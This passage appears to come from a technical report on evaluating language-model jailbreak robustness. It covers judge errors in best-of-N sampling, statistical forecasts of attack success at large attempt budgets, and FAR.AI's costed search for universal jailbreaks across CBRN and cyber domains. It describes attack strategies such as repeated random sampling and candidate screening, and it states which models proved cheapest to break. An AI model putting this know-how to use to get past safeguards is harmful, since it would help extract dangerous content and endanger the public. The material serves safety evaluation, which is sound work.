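False successes accumulate, so a test with many attempts needs a very accurate judge. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of refusals and its errors are independent. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then have an ASR@100 of about 90%. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one refusal in 2,000, or one in 195,000 for a test of 10,000 attempts.

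Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured how often two widely used judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, were right. The test used 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on a small open model, and Biroli then labelled 500 of the four million answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. Biroli's counts imply that Granite Guardian wrongly flagged roughly 4% of harmless answers and the HarmBench classifier roughly 0.06%. At that rate, even the HarmBench classifier would produce about six false successes per request over 10,000 attempts.

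The errors were spread unevenly, contrary to what the simple calculation assumes. For the 20 requests that the model resisted most, Biroli checked 97 of the answers that Granite alone had flagged and found only 2 harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, enough to produce at least one false success in 100 attempts about 76% of the time. Whether an ASR stays below 100% at large budgets depends on these requests, so false successes on them can hide the model's real resistance.

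Judges miss harmful answers too. Biroli labelled 96 of the answers that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful. If that share holds for all 3.8 million such answers, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why evaluators should also read some of the unflagged answers.

A judge's definition of success can matter even more than its error rate. In the repeated-request test by Nguyen and colleagues, the ASR was 100% under the check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the stricter judge. The gap was larger for an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages, which averaged 96.0% under the phrase check and 2.7% under the stricter judge across three models. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into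 English.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four judges and found the judges little better than chance. However, another judge had already flagged every answer in the sample, so the sample contained few plain refusals and was unusually hard to classify. The human labellers considered only 1,437 of the answers harmful. False successes inflated the attack success rate (ASR) of Best-of-N the most. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

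Beyer and colleagues found less distortion. They had people check the flagged answer in runs with only one flag, since those flags were the most likely to be false. After correcting for false flags, they still found repeated sampling far more effective than asking once. Repeated sampling was often less affected by false flags than the single-attempt test, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

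These findings are compatible. If p is well above the judge's error rate, most flags are correct, and the few false ones hardly change the ASR. If p is far below the error rate, nearly every flag is false. Judge errors therefore distort results most in long tests of models that rarely fail, which are the tests a developer needs before relying on a strong safeguard.

In principle the evaluator can subtract the errors. If a judge flags a share q of all answers, catches a share t of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then q = tp + f(1 − p), which gives

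p = (q − f) / (t − f)

With q = 2.5%, t = 90% and f = 2.3%, p is 0.23%. If f is actually 2.4%, p is half that, 0.11%. Because such a small error in f changes p so much, the correction is of little use when q and f are close.

It is safer to collect several flagged answers for each request, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, and have people read them. If 14% of flags are correct, independently of one another, a single flag means a 14% chance that the model has given a harmful answer to that request. Ten flags raise the chance to 78% and twenty to 95%. On Biroli's hardest requests, where only about 2% of flags were correct, twenty flags would give a chance of about one in three. The people reading the answers should therefore spend most of their time on the requests with the fewest flags.

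A second judge can reduce the number of answers that people need to read. In Biroli's audit, 88% of the answers that both judges flagged were harmful. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement between judges cannot replace human checking.

Continuing after the first flagged answer also avoids underestimating the ASR. Hughes and colleagues stopped each run at the first flag. If they then read the answer and rejected it, they counted the request as a failure, even though later attempts might have succeeded. They believe this explains why the ASR on some models seemed to level off at large budgets.

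### Whether the answer is useful

An answer counted as harmful may be of little use to the attacker. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code that would not run could count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required specific details that someone could act on. In their tests of one defence on three models, the number of requests out of 100 on which the attack succeeded fell from 67, 22 and 15 to 24, 8 and 1 under this standard.

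The right standard for success depends on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message can do damage just by existing, while instructions may have to be correct to do any. For instructions, the evaluator should count only useful answers when estimating p. If one in three successes is useful, the attacker needs three times as many attempts on average to get a useful answer.

Correctness is difficult to test on dangerous topics, because few people can check the answers and nobody should try them out. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where answers are easy to verify, and then jailbroke them. They found that jailbreaks often made the answers worse, and called this loss the jailbreak tax. If it applied to every model, an ASR would routinely overstate the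 danger.

More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, it tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Accuracy fell by an average of 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Most of the jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, and Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy partly because it could not decode some of them. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack, an automated search for text that gets past Anthropic's filters.

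Some of the tax remains. Across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on a longer task, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Planning a real attack may resemble that task more than a multiple-choice exam. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release, and their results support that advice for questions with short answers.

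Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak through a fixed template, so their results do not show how good the answers from best-of-N are. Random changes that leave a request readable probably reduce a capable model's accuracy only slightly. But the attacker keeps whichever answer succeeds, and that answer may be unusual in other ways. An evaluator can measure the loss of accuracy by making the same random changes to harmless questions of similar difficulty and comparing the model's accuracy on the changed and original versions. Experts have to read the successful answers to check whether they are unusual in other ways.

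Attackers who cannot safely test the instructions they receive can compare several answers, but those answers may share the same mistake.

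## Predicting success at budgets too large to test

A safety team may be able to make only 100 or 1,000 attempts per request, while an attacker with stolen access could make 100,000. The team therefore has to extrapolate to estimate ASR@N at the attacker's budget. The estimate depends mainly on how many requests have a p close to zero, and the team can learn little about that from a short test.

### Why the success rate rises slowly

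Suppose a test set contains four equal groups of requests, and p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in the respective groups. ASR@N is then 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 24 points, because the number of requests answered grows by roughly the size of one group. After 100 attempts the model has answered almost all the easiest requests, so further attempts at those add almost nothing.

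If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. The average failure rate over many requests, 1 − ASR@N, shrinks much more slowly. Most of the requests still unanswered after N attempts have p below about 1/N, so the failure rate roughly tracks the share of requests that are this hard. If that share is proportional to a fixed power of 1/N, the failure rate also follows a power law.

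Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average failure rate across requests falls as N^(−b) for a large number of attempts N if the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. In the data from the original best-of-N experiment, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each request, while the average over all 159 requests followed a power law for most of the language models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which the average failure rate fell faster than a power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

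### Fitting a straight line

Hughes and colleagues found that their results fitted the formula

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where the logarithm is natural and a and b are constants to estimate from the data. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the failure rate, so the formula is close to the power law above. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b log N. On a graph with log N along the bottom, this is a straight line, which an evaluator can fit by ordinary regression and extend to the right.

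The constant b sets how quickly ASR rises with the number of attempts. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves −log(ASR), so an ASR of 40% at 100 attempts would rise to 63% at 1,000 and 79% at 10,000.

To test the method, Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). They were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well.

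Straight-line fits are less reliable when the test is short. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent and equally large. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that all the points on such a line come from the same attempts, so an error in one carries over to the others. The points also differ in precision. More fundamentally, the power law may hold only at large N. The failure rate could be the sum of a large part that disappears quickly as N grows and a small part that lasts, and a short test would mostly measure the first part.

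The version of the straight-line method that Kazdan and colleagues tested fits a power law to the success rate itself, and it often predicted success rates above 100%. The formula that Hughes and colleagues used cannot exceed 100%, but the same statistical objections apply to it.

### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues model the spread of p directly. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, alpha (α) and beta (β). Its density is

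p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The smaller α is, the more the density piles up near zero.

The failure rate after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another Beta function:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

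The Beta function can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, as B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). Substituting gives

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

The first bracket does not depend on N. The second is close to N^(−α) when N is large, so the failure rate falls as N^(−α). Dividing this result by the same result for a tested budget n cancels the first bracket and leaves

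ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3. For N = 1,000, (n/N)^α is 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5. The failure rate therefore halves from 60% to 30%, and ASR@1,000 is about 70%. An evaluator who assumed that every request had the same p would calculate a failure rate of 0.6^10, or 0.6%, and predict an ASR@1,000 of 99%.

The straight-line formula gave 63% for the same starting point and an exponent of 0.3. The two formulas agree only when the ASR is close to 100%, so an evaluator should not estimate the exponent with one and use it in the other.

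To estimate α and β, the evaluator needs the number of successes k in n attempts at each request. Under the Beta model, the probability of k successes is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across all requests and has a computer find the α and β that make the product largest. This method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as having a small but unknown p.

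Feng and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that puts each request's observed success rate, k/n, into the formula for repeated attempts. The baseline predicts that a request with no observed successes will never succeed, so its predictions are too low. They tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two language models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the Beta model predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The Beta model's largest error was 6 points, and of its twelve predictions, nine were too low and two were too high.

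The Beta curve passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. Where it fitted badly, there were sometimes more requests with p near 0 or near 1 than the curve allows. Some requests may even have a p of exactly zero, for example because a filter always blocks them. If their share is π, the formula becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − C × N^(−α))

where C is the constant Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) from the derivation. The ASR then levels off at 1 − π. A short test cannot distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = 0.00001.

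### Which attack looks worst depends on the budget

The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that weakens another model's refusals. ADV-LLM did better on a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, their attack success rate was 93%, against 75% for ADV-LLM.

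The fitted parameters explain the reversal. In the Beta model the average p is α/(α + β), which is about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random changes. But the failure rate falls faster over repeated attempts when α is larger (although one passage in the paper states the reverse), and α was only 0.16 for ADV-LLM, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. ADV-LLM worked very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, and repetition helped little with the hard ones. An evaluator who compares attacks by single attempts could therefore misjudge which is strongest over many attempts.

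The formula can also be turned round to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a target ASR of τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Predictions work well for targets close to the tested budget. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that three of their combinations would reach 95% success after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true figures were 484, 320 and 223. For distant targets, a small error in α can change the prediction several-fold. With an ASR@100 of 40%, an attacker would need about 400,000 attempts per request to reach 95% if α is 0.3, but about 120,000 if α is 0.35 and 2.1 million if it is 0.25. Publishing such an estimate without its range gives a false impression of precision.

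### Spending the test budget

A more precise estimate of α requires more data, which evaluators can get by testing more requests or making more attempts at each. Feng and colleagues simulated a total budget of 10,000 attempts, with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. In their real data, which had at most 159 requests, the way attempts were divided made little difference. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 attempts each, and 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 each.

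When no suitable requests are left to add, the remaining attempts should go to the hardest ones. Knowing whether an easy request has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 barely improves predictions for large budgets. Kazdan and colleagues therefore direct each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the request with the fewest attempts. This does not distort the fit, because the choice depends only on results already recorded, and the probability formula allows a different n for each request.

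Kazdan and colleagues tested this procedure on stored data for AdvBench (another public set of harmful requests), mathematics problems and programming problems, with 10,000 attempts at each item. Combined with the Beta fit, the procedure predicted success rates at up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than the straight-line method or an earlier fit by Schaeffer and colleagues. In simulations, choosing the hardest items helped most when a few very hard items were mixed with many easy ones. Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the benefit of this choice in the real data.

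### Why an attacker cannot plan on getting every answer

For an attacker who needs an answer to every request on a list, the relevant quantity is the average over the requests of 1/p, the expected number of attempts for each. This average is written E[1/p]. Under the Beta model,

E[1/p] = ∫ p^(α−2) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Near zero the integrand behaves like p^(α−2), and the area under that curve is finite only if α is greater than 1. In that case the average is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. In the fits by Feng and colleagues, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and was below 1 in ten of the twelve combinations.

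On any actual list of requests, the average number of attempts needed is finite as long as every request has some chance of success. An infinite E[1/p] means the few hardest requests account for most of the attempts, and the average tends to keep growing as the list gets longer. The table shows the effect for ASR@100 = 40% and α = 0.3. The attacker stops on each request after the first success or at a fixed limit. The last column assumes ten requests drawn at random.

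| Limit on attempts per request | Requests answered | Average attempts per answer | Chance of answering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 600 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 2,500 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 12,000 | 46% |

The last answers take many more attempts than the average. When the attacker raises the limit from 1,000 to 10,000, each additional answer takes about 11,500 attempts.

An attacker who needs every answer therefore cannot rely on sampling alone, and has to find a better prompt, use another language model or do without some of the answers. An attacker who can use whichever answers come easily does not have this problem. The attacker profile should therefore record whether the attacker needs specific answers, as well as how many. Ten interchangeable scam messages may take a few dozen attempts, while ten specific steps in a dangerous procedure may be impossible to get by sampling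 alone.

### Does the exponent stay fixed?

These forecasts assume that the exponent at 100 attempts still holds at 10,000. Two research groups challenged this in 2026.

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compared plain harmful requests with requests to which an automated method had added adversarial text. For plain requests, the failure rate fell as a power of N, which they call polynomial growth in success. With strong adversarial text, it fell much faster, as N^(−ν) × e^(−μN), where ν and μ are constants and the exponential factor dominates at large N.

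They explain the change with a theorem about the hardest requests. If the added text raises p to at least some minimum on every request, the failure rate shrinks at least as fast as (1 − minimum)^N. A minimum of 0.001 guarantees only a 10% reduction in the failure rate at 100 attempts, but 63% at 1,000 and nearly 100% at 10,000. Without a minimum, some requests can have a p arbitrarily close to zero, which slows the decline.

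Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge. The faster decline was clear on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On a stronger model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even with the adversarial text. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

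Biroli argues that the failure rate falls slowly, but with an exponent that rises as N grows instead of staying fixed. In this account, −log p follows a bell curve across requests, so p has a log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests with p extremely close to zero than any Beta distribution. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the measured exponent was 0.24 at 100 attempts, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The exponent of a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts never exceeded 0.28.

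Another of Biroli's explanations for the exponential decline is that every finite test set has a hardest request. Once N is large enough for an attack to succeed on nearly everything else, that request accounts for most of the remaining failures, and the chance of failing on a single request falls exponentially with N. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential decline began later in the larger subsets, as expected if this explanation is right. Judge errors can have a similar effect, because a judge that wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes makes every request appear to have a p of at least 1%.

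Biroli's explanation could account for the results of Halder and colleagues, but Biroli did not test the kind of attack they used. Strong adversarial text raises p on most requests, so an attack reaches the hardest request in the set sooner. The exponential decline would then appear within the tested budget even if the language model had no minimum p. Evaluators could settle whether there is a minimum by repeating the attacks with larger and larger test sets. If the decline keeps starting later as the set grows, it comes from the size of the set, but if the starting point stops shifting, the attack has created a real minimum.

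Biroli's evidence on forecasting is more direct. Biroli fitted the log-normal model and the Beta model to results from at most 100 augmentations per request, then compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000. The error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, averaged over budgets between 100 and 10,000, was 0.09 for the log-normal model on both language models tested, and 0.22 and 0.29 for the Beta model. This means the log-normal model's predicted failure rate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The log-normal model also did better with a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

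The advantage comes with two reservations. Biroli's fit used 300 answers to each augmentation, or 30,000 per request, so an evaluator with 100 answers per request should expect larger errors. The runs of 10,000 also covered only two small Qwen models. Their augmentations added random noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, which users of a commercial service cannot do. Biroli tried ordinary character changes on one of the two models and found the same general pattern, but only for up to 100 augmentations.

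The infinite-mean result also depends on the choice of model. If −log p is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[1/p] is e^(m + s²/2), which is finite. Biroli's estimates for Qwen2.5-7B, counting only answers that both judges flagged, are m = 6.74 and s = 2.25. The typical request would then take about 850 attempts, and the average would be about 10,600. Under this model, sampling every answer on a long list would take a very large number of attempts, but it would still be possible to budget for them.

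If the exponent rises with N, forecasts that hold it fixed will be too low, which would explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues were mostly too low. Low forecasts are dangerous because they would lead a safety team to believe its model is safer than it is. With ASR@100 at 40%, a fixed exponent of 0.3 gives an ASR of 85% at 10,000 attempts. If the exponent averages 0.5 over that range, the ASR is 94%.

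### Forecasting when no test attempt succeeds

The methods so far need at least some successes. If every attempt at every request fails, the Beta fit is uninformative because its estimate of the average p approaches zero. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on p, but ruling out a success this way requires many more attempts than the attacker would make. After 10,000 failures in a row on one request, an attacker's chance of success is at most about 3% with 100 attempts, but could be as high as 95% with 10,000.

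Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, can predict further because they measure p itself, even when it is tiny. A developer can multiply the probabilities that its model gives to each token of a particular harmful answer to get the probability of the whole answer, without ever seeing the model write it. Jones and colleagues do this for many differently worded queries about the same subject, then estimate the highest p in a much larger collection of queries.

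Jones and colleagues rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues use one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. If the pattern holds, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, and they extend that line.

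Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest p is 10^(−4) and the tenth highest is 10^(−6). The tenth highest is roughly the expected maximum among 100 queries, so going from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent is −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a p of about 1.7%, although a test with one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing.

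Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. An alternative method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than to the ten with the highest p, was too low in 72%.

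The method can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send many different queries once each. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed, because small probabilities add up. For a developer that serves millions of people, this chance may matter more than the success rate of any one attacker.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin. The main tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a language model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any that contained a key term. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%. The forecast also depends heavily on ten data points, and it assumes that future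 queries resemble the tested ones, which would not be true of an attacker who learns from the replies.

### How far to extrapolate, and what to report

An evaluator should first check the method on data already collected. With 1,000 attempts per request, the evaluator can draw 100 of them at random, predict ASR@1,000 and compare the prediction with the measured value. If the prediction is several percentage points too low, a forecast for 10,000 attempts will probably be too low as well, and the exponent may be rising.

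The published errors suggest limits on how far a forecast can go, although these are matters of judgement.

- Up to ten times the tested budget, a single figure with an interval is reasonable. Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both tested forecasts over this distance, with average errors of 2 to 5 points.
- Between ten and a hundred times, the evaluator should give a range, with a fixed exponent at the low end and a rising exponent at the high end. Biroli's runs are the main evidence at this distance, and they cover two small models.
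- Beyond a hundred times, no published test supports a specific ASR. The evaluator can say which requests have already produced harmful answers and assume that a persistent attacker will get more.

A small test set may impose a lower limit. With 100 requests, any ASR above 95% depends on the last five that the model has never answered. If only a few requests remain unanswered, adding harder ones will improve the forecast more than a better formula would.

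The exponent is specific to one combination of requests, attack, language model and judge, so changing any of them requires a new fit. All the methods in this section also assume that attempts do not build on earlier replies. A forecast for random variations therefore does not set an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who revises the prompt after each refusal.

The interval for the Beta forecast comes from the standard error of α. If α is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4. If ASR@100 is 40%, the forecast at 1,000 attempts then lies between 62% and 76%. This interval does not account for uncertainty in ASR@100 or the possibility that the Beta model is wrong, so the true range is wider.

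A published forecast should include the number of requests, the number of attempts per request, the ASR observed at the tested budget and the number of requests with no successes. It should also name the attack, the judge and the formula, and give the exponent with its standard error and the result of the check on existing data. In the running example, the team would report that it measured an ASR of 40% at 100 attempts and predicts 62% to 76% at 1,000. For 10,000 attempts, it would report a prediction of 85% to 94% and explain that the upper figure assumes a rising exponent.

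## Measuring the cost of finding a reliable prompt

The cost of finding a reliable prompt includes the cost of trying the prompts that fail. An evaluator can measure it by running a search and dividing the total cost by the number of reliable prompts found. The most detailed published example is the security leaderboard of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards. Timm and colleagues ran the leaderboard's first tests in late June and July 2026.

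### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues built their 1,000 random and 500 expert candidates from 67 known jailbreak techniques, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations. One experienced tester chose the expert candidates. Each candidate can be used with any harmful request. The candidates stayed the same regardless of a model's replies.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Trying every candidate on every request would have been impractical, so a candidate had to pass three stages in a domain. It first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally at least 54 of all 72 (75%). Only candidates that passed the last stage counted as universal jailbreaks.

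The first stage removes most of the bad candidates with little effort and loses few good ones. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 10% has a 0.5% chance.

An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three automated checks. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the checks together wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If these error rates held for every candidate prompt, a prompt would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low, and its costs per jailbreak too high.

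The 75% standard also assumes one attempt per request. An attacker willing to repeat requests could settle for a weaker prompt and stop searching sooner. A prompt with p = 0.5 on every request would get answers to 75% of requests within two attempts.

### From attempts to dollars

Timm and colleagues also modelled what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak. Their attacker takes candidates in random order, screens each on 8 requests, confirms the survivors on about 100, and stops at the first that works on 75%. The expected cost is the price per attempt, times the number of candidates tried, times the number of attempts per candidate:

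cost = c × (1/w) × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × D

Here c is the price of one attempt, w is the average chance that a candidate passes both the screen and the confirmation, s is the average chance that it passes the screen, and D is a correction for near-duplicates. The term 1/w is the average number of candidates needed to find one that passes both, just as 1/p is the average number of repeated attempts needed for one success.

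Suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, 2% pass both tests and D is 1. On average, the attacker tries 50 candidates and makes 17.5 attempts at each, for a total of 875 attempts costing about $44. Testing all 50 in full would take 5,150 attempts and cost about $258.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. Timm and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that works on exactly 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%:

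[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%, and 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Halving that gap would roughly quadruple the number of attempts. An evaluator who copies the method should also use the pass mark these error rates require, which is 85 successes out of 103. With a pass mark of 78, or 75%, a candidate that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass almost half the time. FAR.AI's cost model uses the lower pass mark, although it first penalizes candidates with middling success rates.

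### Correcting for near-duplicates

Ten working jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or one idea with small variations. To tell these cases apart, Timm and colleagues measure how far each pair of candidates overlaps, by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. They ignore techniques common to every candidate. If n equally good jailbreaks all overlap by the same amount ρ, the correction works out as

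D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

If ten jailbreaks have no overlap, D is 1 and the estimated cost does not change. If their overlap is 0.5, D is 5.5, so they count as fewer than two distinct successes and the estimated cost is 5.5 times higher.

Timm and colleagues argue that a single cluster of working prompts is harder to find than the same number scattered widely. But for an attacker who draws at random from the same pool, the chance that the next candidate works depends only on how many work, not on how similar they are. Correcting for similarity makes more sense for an attacker with different techniques, who may not have the one idea that all the successes share. An evaluator should report the search effort both with and without this correction.

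### What the search found

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per jailbreak, which is total spending on a model divided by its count, was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so total spending was about $3,700 and $5,000. The counts are small enough for chance to matter, and their 95% intervals correspond to about $46 to $74 per jailbreak for Grok and $180 to $440 for Gemini. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts per model, so the average attempt cost at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini.

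The expert's universal jailbreaks, 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini, also tended to work in more domains than the random ones. However, the expert's candidates did best on the same combinations of model and domain as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. The expert therefore seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones. FAR.AI's dollar figures exclude the expert's time. At an assumed $100 an hour, one hour of it would cost more than finding a jailbreak on Grok by random search.

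Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. On the two weaker models, a single attempt with a good prompt was therefore far more effective than sending the plain request ten times.

The table shows the modelled cost of finding a first universal jailbreak, for an attacker who screens candidates and for a "blind" attacker who tests each one in full. No candidate was universal in the biological domain on either model.

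| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening cuts the effort needed to find a reliable prompt by a factor of about 5 to 11. An evaluator who measures only the blind search would therefore overestimate the safeguards' protection against a careful attacker several times over.

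These figures differ from the average cost per jailbreak, so a published search cost is hard to interpret without its definition. For Grok in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives an average of $24, while the modelled cost of a first jailbreak is $206. The modelled cost is higher partly because it includes the correction for near-duplicates and a penalty for less reliable candidates.

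The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the screen from 1 to 30 requests, the median cost across domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini, but Grok's was always lower. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the price of replacing closed accounts. The launch statement says the figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

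### What "over $14,200" means

FAR.AI puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted every candidate. This is a statistical lower bound, derived in the same way as the upper limit on p after a run of refusals. After 1,000 failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 candidates work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a bound in dollars.

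The bound applies only to random combinations of these techniques. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the model's replies. They say such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, although each search costs much more. The test therefore doesn't rule out an attacker using one of these methods and spending less than $14,200 in total.

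The bound may also be too high for an attacker who screens candidates carefully. FAR.AI gives the same bound with and without screening. Under its formula, an attacker whose screen rejected nearly every candidate would make about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, which would reduce the bound to about $1,100. That would weaken the evidence for a hundredfold difference in cost between models, but it would not change the number of universal jailbreaks found, which was 63 on Grok and none on the two strongest models.

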